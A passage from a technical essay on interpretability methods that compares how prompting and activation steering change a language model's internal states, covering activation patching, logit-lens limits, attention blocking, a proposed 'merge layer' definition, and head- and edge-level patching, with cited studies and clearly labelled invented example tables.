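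In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024), residual-stream patches on a Llama 3.1 8B model suggested that a switch in the model's task was complete after layer 16. Showing that attention in layers 13 to 16 had brought in the information required patching the attention outputs. Residual-stream patches could not show this because, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, a state copied from layer $N$ already includes the effects of everything the donor computed in earlier layers.

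We can get more detail by patching only what each layer adds to the residual stream, $h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$. If the instruction works through layer 12 and the vector through layer 15, this sweep can separate them, unlike the sweep over whole states. It still can't distinguish two routes through different heads of the same layer.

### Results that hold by construction

Some patches give the same result in any model. Copying the residual stream at every position makes the recipient run match the donor run from that layer on. If both runs answer "perro", the patched run will also answer "perro", whether the patch is at layer 9 or layer 30.

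When the vector is added only at the last token, earlier positions are the same in the steered and base runs because they can't attend to the last one. A last-token patch therefore overwrites the only difference between the two runs. From layer 8 on, copying the steered state into the base run must give a score of 1, and copying the base state into the steered run must give 0. Copying the prompted state into either run must give the same output.

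That leaves three informative curves for last-token patches: prompted into base, steered into prompted, and base into prompted. The others are still worth computing, because any deviation from their expected values reveals a bug. If we add the vector at several positions or patch a single layer's output, all six curves can differ.

If two runs give the same probabilities, their final states must also agree in everything that affects those probabilities, even if their earlier computations had nothing in common. Evidence of a merge therefore has to come from a layer before the model has computed the answer.

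### Stopping before the answer is readable

Variengien and Winsor (2023) show in *Look Before You Leap* that the effect of a patch depends on the layer. They gave models a short story and a question about it, then copied the last token's state from one prompt (the donor) into another (the recipient) with a different story and question. In Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, patches before layer 13 left the recipient's answer unchanged. Patches at layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the donor's question about the recipient's story. The state at those layers contained the question, and later layers still had to find the answer. After layer 27, patches made the model give the donor's answer.

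In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the mixed answer had at least 70% of the normal probability for a correct answer. A merge in this middle range would show that prompting and steering give later layers a similar request, while a merge after layer 27 might only show that both runs had reached the same word.

The middle range ends where the answer becomes readable. The logit lens tests for this by applying the model's final normalization and output matrix to an intermediate state, as if it were the last one. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used it on 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Function vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the answer became readable only at layers 28 to 32. That leaves about 20 layers to search for a merge.

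But the logit lens can miss an answer that is already present in the state. In 10 of Nadaf's 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the lens did not reveal the correct answer at any layer. A small neural network trained to read the answer from the state succeeded in five of those ten. Setting the limit with the most sensitive method available is therefore safer.

Nadaf took the main readings without steering. Adding the vectors changed the readings a lot in Mistral models, but hardly at all in Llama and Gemma models on the tasks where the lens had failed. For a merge test, we should therefore take readings in both the prompted and steered runs.

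Equal readings before this limit do not show that the runs have merged either. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B on labeling descriptions of animals as "dog" or "cat", after eight demonstrations that were either all labeled "cat" or had mixed labels. On items that described a dog, the logit lens favored "dog" almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11 in both conditions. By layer 14, this had fallen to 0% with the uniform labels and 49% with the mixed ones. The runs therefore differed in something that later layers used, even while their logit lens readings matched.

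### Closing the routes around a patch

After a patch, later layers can still get the same information elsewhere. If we copy the steered state into the prompted run and the model still writes in Spanish, that may be because later heads attended to the instruction again.

We can close this route by blocking attention to the instruction after the patched layer. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, did this for translation prompts, without patching. They set the attention scores for the prompt's examples, and in some conditions its instructions, to minus infinity before the softmax, so later layers could not read those tokens. They repeated the experiment with the block starting at each layer in turn.

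Blocking attention to the instructions and examples from an early layer onward made translation fail almost completely. As the starting layer moved through the middle layers, quality rose in steep jumps and then leveled off. In Llama 7B, which has 32 layers, the plateau began at about layer 18 for English to French and layer 14 for French to English. After that, attending to the instructions and examples improved translation little or not at all. The plateau is specific to that part of the prompt, because when Sia and colleagues also blocked attention to the sentence being translated, they found that translation depended on that sentence until much later layers.

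This experiment gives an estimate of where to expect a merge. Before the plateau, the prompted run still depends on the instruction's tokens, and the state at other tokens is incomplete.

Blocking attention to the instruction has two complications. The word "dog" comes after the instruction, so the state at that token may already contain some of the instruction's effect. And when a head can't attend to the instruction, its attention shifts to other tokens, which can itself change the output. Blocking attention to the neutral text in the base run shows how large that side effect is.

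We can also leave the instruction or demonstrations out of the run we patch into. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) ran a model on demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and stored the last token's state at an intermediate layer. They copied it into a run that contained only the real query and an arrow. Across 18 tasks, the patched runs kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of normal prompting, compared with 10–20% without demonstrations or a patch. This directly measures the prompted-into-base curve in a run with no demonstrations to reread. Because the donor run used a dummy query, it couldn't supply the real answer.

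When the recipient is a steered run, it may receive the vector again after the patch. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) added its vector at layer 40 at every token position during generation. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) added in-context vectors at all layers and positions. If we patch a run like this at layer 20, the vector is added again at layer 21. We therefore have to switch off the injection after the patched layer, including at later tokens. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) added its vector only once, at the last prompt token, so there is no later injection to switch off.

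A vector added once stays in the residual stream, because later layers add to the stream without clearing it. Shih and colleagues tested how long the model depends on the vector by adding it at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. If the model had turned the vector into a new representation of the task by then, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases they tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. Much of the effect first survived when they subtracted the vector at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.

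These results are evidence against an early conversion into a separate task state. They do not rule out an early merge, since a prompted state that contains the same direction could still match the steered state at an earlier layer. The late survival is also hard to interpret, because other vectors of matched size had begun to affect the answer by layers 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama.

### How much to replace at once

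The last token is a natural site to patch, but some behaviors depend on information at several positions. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) copied the last position's state from a run with demonstrations into one without useful demonstrations. On a knowledge task, with three or more demonstrations, the patched model was about as accurate as with normal prompting. On a categorization task, its accuracy stayed near chance, at 50%. So if patching the last token gives a flat curve across layers, the patch may cover too few positions.

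Patching all the positions that the runs share avoids this problem but makes the test less informative. Suppose the vector enters only at the last token, and we copy every position after the instruction from the prompted run into the steered run. This produces a prompted run whose instruction turns into neutral text partway through the network. The test then measures how much later layers still attend to the instruction, not how steering works, because the patch has removed the vector's effect. If we also block attention to the neutral text, nothing from the steered run can affect the answer.

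We also have to choose how many layers to patch. Patching a single layer's output may have little effect if the behavior depends on several layers together. In Pythia-1B, Liu copied attention outputs from runs with correctly labeled demonstrations into runs with uniform labels. Patching layers 7, 11 and 10 individually closed 48%, 42% and 26% of the gap between the runs, and patching all three together closed 98%. In Llama 3.2 1B, patching the best single layer closed only 7%, but patching the best five together closed 89%.

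Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) found a similar result with attention heads in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They copied head outputs from a run with a worked example in its prompt into a run whose example gave only the answer. Patching single heads had no meaningful effect, but patching several together shifted the output toward that of the run with the worked example. Flat curves from patching one layer or head at a time are therefore weak evidence that a set of them is irrelevant.

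*Steer Like the LLM* recommends studying how prompting works at one layer by replacing only that layer in an otherwise prompted run. Its comparison of steering methods suggested that different vectors can lead to similar activations, so similar activations don't necessarily come from similar contributions at each layer.

We can also overwrite the last token's state after every remaining layer, so that the recipient cannot restore its own state in between. Shih and colleagues used this all-layer patch as a reference for their one-layer patch. Because it includes the final layer, it necessarily reproduces the donor's next-token prediction. A repeated patch can help locate a merge only if it stops before the answer becomes readable.

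### Setting the prompt against the vector

Much of the ambiguity disappears if the two runs produce different outputs. Suppose we prompt for French in one run and steer toward Spanish in the other, so that the prompted run translates "dog" as "chien" and the steered run translates it as "perro". If we copy the activations at a site from one run into the other, we can see whether the output follows the donor or the recipient.

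In the toy model with separate routes, A carries French from the instruction and B carries Spanish from the vector. Copying A into the steered run leaves B in place, so the two languages compete. If both runs use A, the same patch replaces Spanish with French and the model answers "chien". The patch now distinguishes the two cases, whereas it gave the same result in every column of the table.

Hendel and colleagues ran a version of this test with task states from two prompted runs. They gave the model demonstrations of one task and overwrote the last token's state with the state from a run on another task. In one pair, the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the inserted state came from a task that turned them into "-ing" forms. The model gave the "-ing" form on 95% of items. For two other pairs of tasks, it followed the inserted state 77% and 78% of the time. The demonstrations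 remained available to later layers, but the model mostly did not follow them.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) swapped an attention layer's output between two sequences with different transition probabilities. The model's predictions then resembled those of a predictor that infers the probabilities from one sequence and applies them to the current state of the other. These experiments show that the design works for prompted activations, but not how activations produced by a steering vector would behave in the same place.

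For our comparison, the most useful last-token patch copies the steered Spanish state into the French-prompted run. Later layers can still attend to the French instruction, so this patch tests whether the copied state outweighs it. Copying the French-prompted state into the steered run is less useful when the steering vector is added only at the last token, because the patch then removes the vector completely.

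We should repeat the test with the languages exchanged, because a large vector, or a language that the model favors, may determine the output for reasons unrelated to a shared site. The scoring should also allow for other answers. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) copied states between translation prompts that differed in both word and target language, and recorded the probability of all four combinations. With one word and two languages, we can record the probabilities of "chien", "perro" and everything else combined. If both words become less likely, the patch has probably damaged the model. Using different words in the two runs also tests what information a state carries, but that test needs its own controls.

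### A working definition

"Merge layer" is not an established term, and the definition proposed here is meant for this comparison only. For a given site, it is the earliest layer, at or after the one where the vector enters, at which all of these hold:

1. Copying either the prompted or the steered state into the base run gives a recovery score of at least 0.8.
2. Copying the base state into either run gives a score of at most 0.2, with the instruction blocked and the injection switched off after the patch.
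3. Each state can replace the other with a score of at least 0.8 under the same conditions.
4. When the prompt and the vector conflict, the output follows the donor on at least 80% of items.
5. The answer is readable on fewer than 10% of items in either run.

The first four conditions should also hold at every later layer up to the one where the answer becomes readable. Otherwise, a single layer that met them by chance could count as a merge. Variengien and Winsor also used an 80% threshold to mark their layer ranges, and they call it arbitrary. It is arbitrary here too, so it is worth checking whether 70% or 90% would move the result by more than a layer or two.

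Take invented scores for a vector that enters only at the last token of layer 8. The instruction is blocked after the patch, except in the conflict test:

| Layer | Prompted into base | Base into prompted | Steered into prompted | Follows steered donor in conflict | Answer readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 35% | 0% |
| 12 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 58% | 0% |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 88% | 3% |
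| 20 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 94% | 6% |
| 24 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 98% | 71% |

Layer 16 is the first of the layers shown to meet every condition. The steered state can replace the prompted one from layer 8 on, as expected, since the steered state is already sufficient by itself. The prompted-into-base score changes most. By layer 16, enough of the instruction's effect has reached the last token for later layers to produce Spanish without attending to the instruction again.

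That makes layer 16 the earliest point where the runs could share a mechanism at this site. The two states may still contain different signals that separate heads turn into the same word, as happened with A and B in the toy model. Patching individual components can test this.

Some pairs of runs may have no merge layer. If the prompted-into-base score reaches 0.8 only after the answer is readable, patching the last token gives no evidence that the computations merge before the output. We would then patch more positions, since the behavior may also depend on other tokens.

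A swap may also fail simply because the vector contains less information than the prompted state. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) compared copying states with adding vectors on a task where a model learns the structure of a graph from its prompt. Copying a state from a matched run restored the behavior almost completely, while adding one average vector to many inputs restored it only partly. The paper suggests that the vector captured the general type of graph but missed details of the particular one. Prompting and steering could therefore share a general task signal even when a complete swap fails.

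## Checking whether steering recreates the state a prompt produces

Shih and colleagues tested two predictions of the idea that a steering vector works by recreating the state a prompt produces at the same point in the model, and both failed. If the idea were right, the prompted and steered runs would merge at the layer where the vector enters, which is the earliest layer possible. Copying the prompted state into that layer would then produce the behavior. The vector would also keep working when shrunk to its natural scale, meaning the size of the change that the prompt itself makes there.

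### The test on two models

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense and Llama 3.1 8B to translate English into Spanish. Each prompt had ten demonstrations and a query. The prompted run had correct demonstrations. A run with shuffled demonstrations takes the place of the base run, but unlike a plain input, it contains wrong pairings that later layers can keep attending to.

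Shih and colleagues added the vector at the last token, at layer 7 in Qwen (coefficient 15) and layer 8 in Llama (coefficient 10). They chose these settings because steering worked well with them, then ran the comparison on 64 new prompts per model. They scored each run by the margin between the right answer and another answer from the same set, such as "perro" against "gato" for the query "dog". A vector that made all Spanish words equally more likely would not raise this margin.

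For a reference, they overwrote the last token's state with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and at every later layer. Both models then preferred the right answer on all 64 prompts. The average margin rose by 4.41 nats in Qwen and 2.64 nats in Llama, where a nat is a unit of log-probability. These gains multiply the odds of the right answer against the alternative by about 82 and 14. This patch succeeds by construction, so it only sets the scale for the other results:

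| Change made to the shuffled run | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted state at the chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Prompted state at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector at natural scale | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| The prompt's own change, enlarged to the vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average change from 45 other prompts, same size | 0.613 | 0.085 |
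| Steering vector for another task, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Copying the prompted state at one layer had almost no effect. In Qwen it closed 1.4% of the gap, or about 0.06 nats, and in Llama the 95% confidence interval included zero. The steering vector closed 54% of the gap in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but it was much larger than the change the prompt made at that layer. Correct demonstrations changed the last token's state by a vector with a median length of 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The steering vectors had lengths of 210.80 and 20.22, or 77 and 26 times as long. When scaled down to the length of the prompt's change, they had no detectable effect.

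### Size and direction

A push this large might change the answer regardless of its direction. The last four rows of the table test this with other directions of the same length. In Llama, only the Spanish vector clearly raised the margin. In Qwen, three of the four alternatives did about as well as the past-tense vector, and the random direction was much weaker. The intervals in Qwen are wide (0.384 to 0.720 for the past-tense vector), so the order of the top four is unreliable.

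Shih and colleagues do not explain the difference, and they warn against reading it as a general contrast between Qwen and Llama, because the task, layer and strength also differ. Relative to the natural change, Qwen's vector was about three times as large as Llama's, which might make direction less important. The task may also matter. A past-tense verb usually looks much like its present tense, so any steering that makes the model rely on the query instead of the shuffled demonstrations could help. Running both tasks on both models, with vectors at equal multiples of the natural change, would separate these explanations.

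These controls are worth running before any patching between prompted and steered runs. If a vector for an unrelated task works equally well, a component that carries the steering effect may respond to many kinds of large changes to the activations. We can test this by patching the same component in a run steered with the unrelated vector.

### The prompted state may have been incomplete

The origin of the vectors makes the failure of the one-layer patch less surprising. Shih and colleagues built the Spanish vector from the output of one attention head in Llama, and the past-tense vector from three heads in Qwen. If their labels follow the usual order of layer and then head, the Llama head is in layer 13 and the Qwen heads are in layers 16 to 18. Those heads come after layers 7 and 8, so the steered state at layer 8 contains a signal that the prompted run adds only later.

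This gives another way to judge the vector's size. With a coefficient of 10, the Llama vector is ten times the head's average output on correct prompts, and the combined output of the Qwen heads is multiplied by 15. These excesses are still large but much smaller than 26 and 77, so the vector's relative size depends on which part of the prompted run we compare it with.

If later layers use the heads' output in the same way in both runs, the runs could merge soon after layer 13 in Llama. The test that adds the vector and later subtracts it (see the discussion of closing routes around a patch) is compatible with this. Shih and colleagues built eight vectors per model from four tasks and kept the seven that steered clearly. Subtracting any of them before the late layers removed its task-specific effect. We would expect this if the components that use the vector come after the heads that normally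 produce it, because subtracting the vector early removes it before they can use it. But the test does not identify those components, and the result would be the same if they played no part in ordinary prompting.

We could test this more directly with a layer sweep, copying the prompted state at each layer from 8 onward to find where it begins to work. Hendel and colleagues' experiments suggest that it would work at some layer, since their states from intermediate layers restored most of the accuracy of normal prompting and mostly overrode conflicting demonstrations. They used other models, though, so this is only a reason to expect success.

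Shih and colleagues tested one task at one layer in each model and patched only the last token. Their result is good evidence that steering does not recreate the prompted state at those sites. But the task state could still be spread over several tokens, or the two runs' computations could merge at a later layer.

### Remapped answer labels

The vector might also carry a general signal to choose the correct answer. To test this, Shih and colleagues kept the task fixed but changed which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93.3% of pairs and Llama on 70.3%.

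Let $g_0$ be the change that steering makes to the margin of label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and $g_1$ the same change when label 1 is correct. They split the effect into two parts:

$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}$$

$S$ is positive if steering favors the correct label. $T$ measures a preference for one particular label, regardless of what it stands for. In Qwen, $S$ was −0.315 and $T$ was −1.094, which means steering moved the margin toward label 1 by 1.41 when label 0 was correct and by 0.78 when label 1 was correct. In Llama, $S$ was −0.250 and $T$ was 0.225.

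So these vectors do not work as an abstract "correct answer" signal. This is weaker evidence about whether prompting and steering share a mechanism, because a mechanism that both runs use to produce Spanish words need not help a model choose between labels. Running the same test on states from correctly prompted runs would allow a comparison. If those states also favored a fixed label, the result would no longer count against a shared mechanism.

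### An edit that later steps use as a state

Shih and colleagues' state-tracking experiment, mentioned earlier for the low cosine similarity between its two edits, is also a positive control that shows what we would see if an edit supplied a state that later computation uses.

The model reads a series of moves and writes the resulting state after each one. The state consists of a position, which depends only on which moves occurred, and a hidden bit, which depends on their order. From any position, some moves flip the bit and others leave it unchanged. Shih and colleagues edited the internal representation of the bit at layer 12, without changing the token the model had written, then looked at the next bit the model predicted.

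Suppose the edit changes the bit from 1 to 0. The model should then predict 0 if the next move leaves the bit alone and 1 if the move flips it. An edit that only made the token for 0 more likely would produce 0 in both cases. Both edits would get a perfect score if we tested only moves that leave the bit alone, so we have to test each edit with both kinds of move to tell them apart.

The model gave the bit implied by the actual move more often than the bit implied by a different move, by 57 percentage points in one version of the task and 68 in the other. Shih and colleagues also copied in a state from another sequence, where it had led to a different next bit. The model followed the current move on 80% of items in one version and 90% in the other, so it rarely repeated the donor sequence's next bit. Edits of the same rank in random directions produced the intended bit about 2% of the time.

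The training controls show that a state can be readable from the activations without the model using it. The hidden bit was perfectly readable at the edited token in every model, because the token explicitly states the bit. But the edit redirected the next prediction only in models trained to write the intermediate states. The original model and one trained only on final answers stayed at chance. Results were similar in Mistral-7B, where the trained model used the edited bit on 93% and 94% of items.

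Translation and tense have no known update rule of this kind, so Shih and colleagues could not repeat the test on their steering vectors. A weaker version seems possible, though. We could induce Spanish by steering in one run and by prompting in the other, then ask for either the singular or the plural in both. A general Spanish signal should produce "perro" or "perros" as requested, while a push toward one particular word should not. But ordinary prompting may not produce a state as compact as the one these models learned through training.

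### Steered states that no prompt reaches

Shih and colleagues measured a mismatch at particular sites, but Mishra and colleagues claim more generally that no prompt produces exactly the state of a steered run. They start from the fact that a model has a finite vocabulary and context window, so only finitely many prompts are possible, and each produces one state at a given layer and position. These states are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector moves the model's state away from one of them, and there is no reason for it to land exactly on another.

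The proof treats the squared distance between the steered state and a candidate prompt's state as a function of the model's weights. If the model's activation functions are smooth enough, this distance is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, so the proof only needs to construct one set of weights for which the distance is not zero. An exact match then has probability zero for weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution. The proof relies on earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues, which showed that this kind of result still holds after a finite number of training steps.

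Steering vectors are not random, since researchers compute them from the model's own weights, so Mishra and colleagues prove a separate theorem for difference-of-means vectors. They also show that if a vector is chosen to match another prompt's state at one token, the two runs almost surely differ again at the next token.

The theorem for difference-of-means vectors assumes at least two prompts in each contrast set, some difference in length between the sets, and no position at which every prompt in a set has the same token. The paper states that all practical contrast sets meet these conditions. Taken literally, the last condition fails for chat prompts, which share the markers around the user's message. I doubt this undermines the conclusion, because the condition is only used to construct the example weights, and another construction could probably avoid it. More importantly, the proof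 applies to exact real numbers, so it does not cover quantized models, although an experiment with a 4-bit model gave the same outcome as the others. The proof also does not show how close a prompt can come to the steered state.

They also looked for matching prompts in three models with up to about 1 billion parameters. One method tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that reproduces the recorded state, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompt from unsteered states, but for steered states it failed at the first token every time. The test was narrow because the candidate prompt had to be the same length as the original. When they instead kept the token that came closest to reproducing the state at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it without the steered behavior.

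In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 demonstrations of steered responses before the request. With 32 or more, the behavior of Llama 3.2 1B came to resemble its steered behavior, yet its activations moved further from the steered ones. They conclude that prompting and steering work by different means. They may be right, but distance in the full residual stream has the same weakness as cosine similarity. Dozens of demonstrations change the state in many ways unrelated to the behavior, and most of those changes may have no effect on later components.

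They also use their theorem to argue against Bigelow and colleagues' account, in which demonstrations and steering both change the model's belief in a concept. I don't think the theorem is strong enough to support this argument. Nikolaou and colleagues show that any two different prompts also produce different states almost surely. This includes "Answer in Spanish" and "Reply in Spanish", but we would not conclude that those prompts work by different mechanisms. The size of the difference matters, as does whether it affects the components that use the state.

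### Searching for text that comes close

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* tests the separate question of whether a prompt can come near a steered state. The target was the activations produced by adding an "answer in German" vector at four layers, at the chat-template tokens between the request and the response. The search started from a row of x's and looked for a 20-token suffix to the request that produced similar activations at those layers and tokens. Over 250 steps, it used gradients to choose promising single-token replacements and picked among them by squared distance to the target.

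On 30 requests to Gemma 2 2B, adding the vector directly produced German answers 90% of the time, and the suffixes did so 86.7% of the time. On three other small models, the suffixes succeeded on 96.7% to 100% of requests. These results do not contradict the proof, because the search only had to find an approximate match at a few tokens. Matching more of the run seems harder. When the search placed its text before the request and also had to match steered states at the request's own tokens, the success rate on Gemma fell from 60% to 33%.

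German answers are weak evidence that a suffix recreates the steered state, because the suffix could get them by simply asking for German. Still, the activation target seems to help, since the same kind of search succeeded on only 36.7% of requests when it aimed to make Gemma begin with a fixed German sentence. A useful baseline would be the distance between the steered state and the state after a plain "Please answer in German". If the optimized suffix came much closer to the steered state than this instruction did, that would show that a prompt can nearly reach the state, but not that normal prompts do.

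The thesis also ran the procedure in reverse. It averaged the changes that the suffixes made to Gemma's activations over the 30 requests, then added the average as a steering vector. This vector produced German on 66.7% of requests at its original size and 80% at double that size. Even at its original size, the vector probably changed the activations more than the suffix did, because it was added at four layers and the change recorded at each later layer already included effects passed on from earlier ones. The result therefore may not count as steering at natural scale, which failed in Shih and colleagues' experiment. The suffixes were also optimized to imitate steering, so the changes they made may not be typical of prompts.

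### Prompting as a simple geometric map

We can also start from the prompt and ask how closely its effect resembles adding a vector. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same texts or images under two prompts. For example, one prompt asked for the topic of a short story and the other for its emotion. They recorded the last prompt token's state at every layer, then fitted maps that turn the states from the first prompt into those from the second.

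The simplest map is a translation, which adds the same vector to every state. For paired inputs, the best such vector is the difference of means, so this is ordinary steering at the natural scale. The second map also allows rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. The third lets each of the aligned axes stretch separately, and the fourth, an affine map, lets dimensions mix in any linear way. The last is a small neural network, which can capture nonlinear changes. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted the maps on four-fifths of the inputs and tested them on the rest.

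In three language models and three vision-language models, translation explained the largest share of the change and the affine map added the second-largest. A nonlinear map added little beyond the affine map. Translation dominated in early layers, and the more flexible maps contributed mostly in middle and late layers.

They then replaced the last token's state at one layer of the topic run with its mapped version and let the model continue. Translation alone shifted the answers substantially toward the second prompt's task, and each more flexible map brought the behavior closer to normal prompting. The affine map was the first to nearly restore the arrangement of states that the second prompt produces, in which stories with the same emotion lie close together.

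Shih and colleagues found no effect from a vector at natural scale, but their experiment differed in several ways. Cheng and Kriegeskorte used instructions instead of demonstrations, so the recipient contained no shuffled examples, and they patched at every layer in turn instead of at one early layer. A patch shortly before the output can change the answer even if an early one has no effect. The natural change also grows with depth, by roughly one to two orders of magnitude relative to the state's size, so a natural-scale vector is a stronger intervention in late layers. The two results are compatible if natural-scale vectors begin to work only once the prompt has built up most of its effect.

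A single translation adds the same vector to every input's state, so by itself it cannot provide information about whether a story is sad or joyful. When it helps the model name the right emotion, the information about the story must come from the original state or from other tokens. A steering vector has the same limit at the point where it enters the model.

At the injection site, a steering vector changes every input's state by the same amount, but in later layers the change can vary with the input, because later components respond to the vector and the input together. To test for a merge, we could use the same inputs to fit two maps at each layer, one from base states to prompted states and another from base states to steered states. The second map is a pure translation at the injection site. If the runs merge in a later layer, the two maps should mix dimensions in the same way there,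 and each should predict the other run's states on new inputs. Success would not show that the same components produced the changes, but failure at every layer would make a merge at the tested token less likely.

### Different states, same later components

As with cosine similarity, a difference across the whole stream may have little effect on a head that reads only a small part of it. Such a head can respond similarly to a prompted state and to a steered state that no prompt produces. The theorem makes an exact match unlikely even in the part the head reads, but a small difference there usually changes the output only slightly.

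Normalization complicates this. Before a head or an MLP reads the stream, the model rescales it to a roughly constant length, so a large vector in any direction shrinks everything else. Take invented numbers for a stream of length 10 before the instruction or the vector has any effect, with 3 units in a direction that encodes the word "dog". The instruction adds 5 units in a "Spanish" direction. The steering vector has a length of 50, with 20 units in the Spanish direction and the rest in directions unrelated to anything already present. Dividing each signal by the total length of the stream gives:

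| Run | Length of the stream | Spanish signal after rescaling | "Dog" signal after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 11.2 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Steered | 51.0 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

A head that reads the Spanish direction receives nearly the same signal in both runs, even though the residual stream's norm is more than four times as large in the steered run. A head that reads the word receives less than a quarter of its usual signal in the steered run. The two runs could therefore share the component that selects the language, while the component that identifies the word works much less well under steering. A vector this large may also cause other components to make offsetting changes that wouldn't occur with any prompt.

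For this reason, we should compare what later components read from the prompted and steered states. For an attention head, we can normalize the states, pass them through the head's query, key and value matrices, and measure the difference between the results. For an MLP, we can compare neuron activations. If these values agree at a layer where the full states are far apart, the difference between the states does not affect those components. If the values disagree, the components may still produce similar outputs, and we can find out only by patching them.

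## Patching heads, MLPs and the connections between them

Once we have used a layer sweep to find a possible merge layer, we can test whether the same heads and MLPs act on the state in both runs. We first patch one component at a time, then the connections between components.

### Heads and MLPs

We store each component's output at the last token in the base, prompted and steered runs, then apply the same six patches as in the layer sweep. A component whose results match the pattern expected of a shared site is a good candidate for the shared mechanism. If a component is both sufficient and necessary for the behavior in only one run, it belongs to that run's own route.

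For the first word of the answer, the search for shared components can start at the injection layer, because the steered run matches the base run in all earlier layers.

In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) use a pair of complete responses to measure a head's effect on behaviors that spread over a whole response. They prepare one response to "Talk in prose. What is time?" and another to "Talk in verse. What is time?" They then run the model on the prose prompt, replace one head's output with its value from the verse prompt, and compute the log-probability of the verse response minus that of the prose response. This step needs no judge because the model doesn't generate new text.

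They ranked heads this way for refusal, sycophancy and verse in three models with about 10 to 14 billion parameters. Steering the top heads succeeded 40% of the time, averaged over many strengths and numbers of heads, compared with 27% for random heads. Heads that carry a prompt's effect are therefore often good places to steer. This links prompting and steering only loosely, because the vectors acted directly on the chosen heads, and a vector in the residual stream might never affect them. On one test set, steering a random 3% of heads also controlled sycophancy completely, so steering a head can produce a behavior even if the head has no special role in it.

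In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) also removed heads from prompted runs. They compared system prompts that ask for a persona, such as "evil" or "humorous", with neutral ones. In each of the two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, three heads in one attention layer contributed strongly to the difference for all six personas. Steering any of these heads under a neutral prompt strengthened the persona. In Qwen, they then set these heads to zero under the persona prompt, along with similar heads in two nearby layers. The persona score dropped sharply, but not when they removed random heads instead.

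The same heads can therefore produce a persona when steered and help produce it when the model is prompted. But the usual steering vector may not act through them. In Llama, Izawa and colleagues added their residual-stream vector after layer 16, so its effect could not pass through the three heads in layer 14. The vector may instead supply what those heads would normally add. For the hallucination persona in Qwen, they added the vector after layer 16, before the three heads in layer 20. Resetting those heads in that steered run would test whether they carry the vector's effect too.

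Resetting activations to their base values would be safer than setting them to zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) cites a warning that zeros may lie outside a model's normal range and break the model even when the component is unimportant.

### Single connections

Patching a component's output changes the input of every later component that reads it. Suppose a head in layer 18 writes a Spanish signal, and both an MLP in layer 22 and the output layer read it. The instruction and the vector might both act through this head, but one through the MLP and the other directly on the output. Patching the head's output changes both paths at once, so it can't show which path the instruction or the vector uses.

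Because the residual stream is a sum, we can change what a single reader receives. To patch the connection, or edge, from component $u$ to component $v$, we leave $u$'s output in the stream and replace it only in $v$'s input:

$$x_v \leftarrow x_v + (u_{\text{donor}} - u_{\text{recipient}})$$

Here $x_v$ is the stream at $v$'s input. If $v$ is an attention head, we can patch its query, key and value inputs separately, which shows whether $u$ affects which positions the head attends to or what it copies from them.

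The drawback is the number of edges. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 in GPT-2 small, an early, very small language model. Llama 3.2 3B has 124,441 from layer 12 onward, and testing each one exactly would take that many runs for every item and type of patch.

### Estimating the effect of an edge

A gradient shows how the margin responds to a small change in $v$'s input. Edge attribution patching multiplies this gradient by the change that an exact patch would make:

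$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u,v) = (u_{\text{donor}} - u_{\text{recipient}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}$$

where $m$ is the margin. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every edge at once. The estimate is accurate if the margin changes in a straight line between the two values, and poor if the line bends.

Suppose an edge carries 0 units of a signal in the base run and 2 in the steered run. The first unit raises the margin by 6 and the second adds nothing, so the true effect is 6. Multiplying the gradient by the 2-unit change gives an estimate of 12 with the base run's gradient, which is 6, and 0 with the steered run's gradient, which is 0.

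To reduce this error, Hanna and colleagues average the gradient over several points between the two runs, a technique called integrated gradients. In the example, ten evenly spaced points from 0.1 to 1.9 give an average gradient of 3, and the estimate is 2 × 3 = 6. Cheng and colleagues adapted the method to steering:

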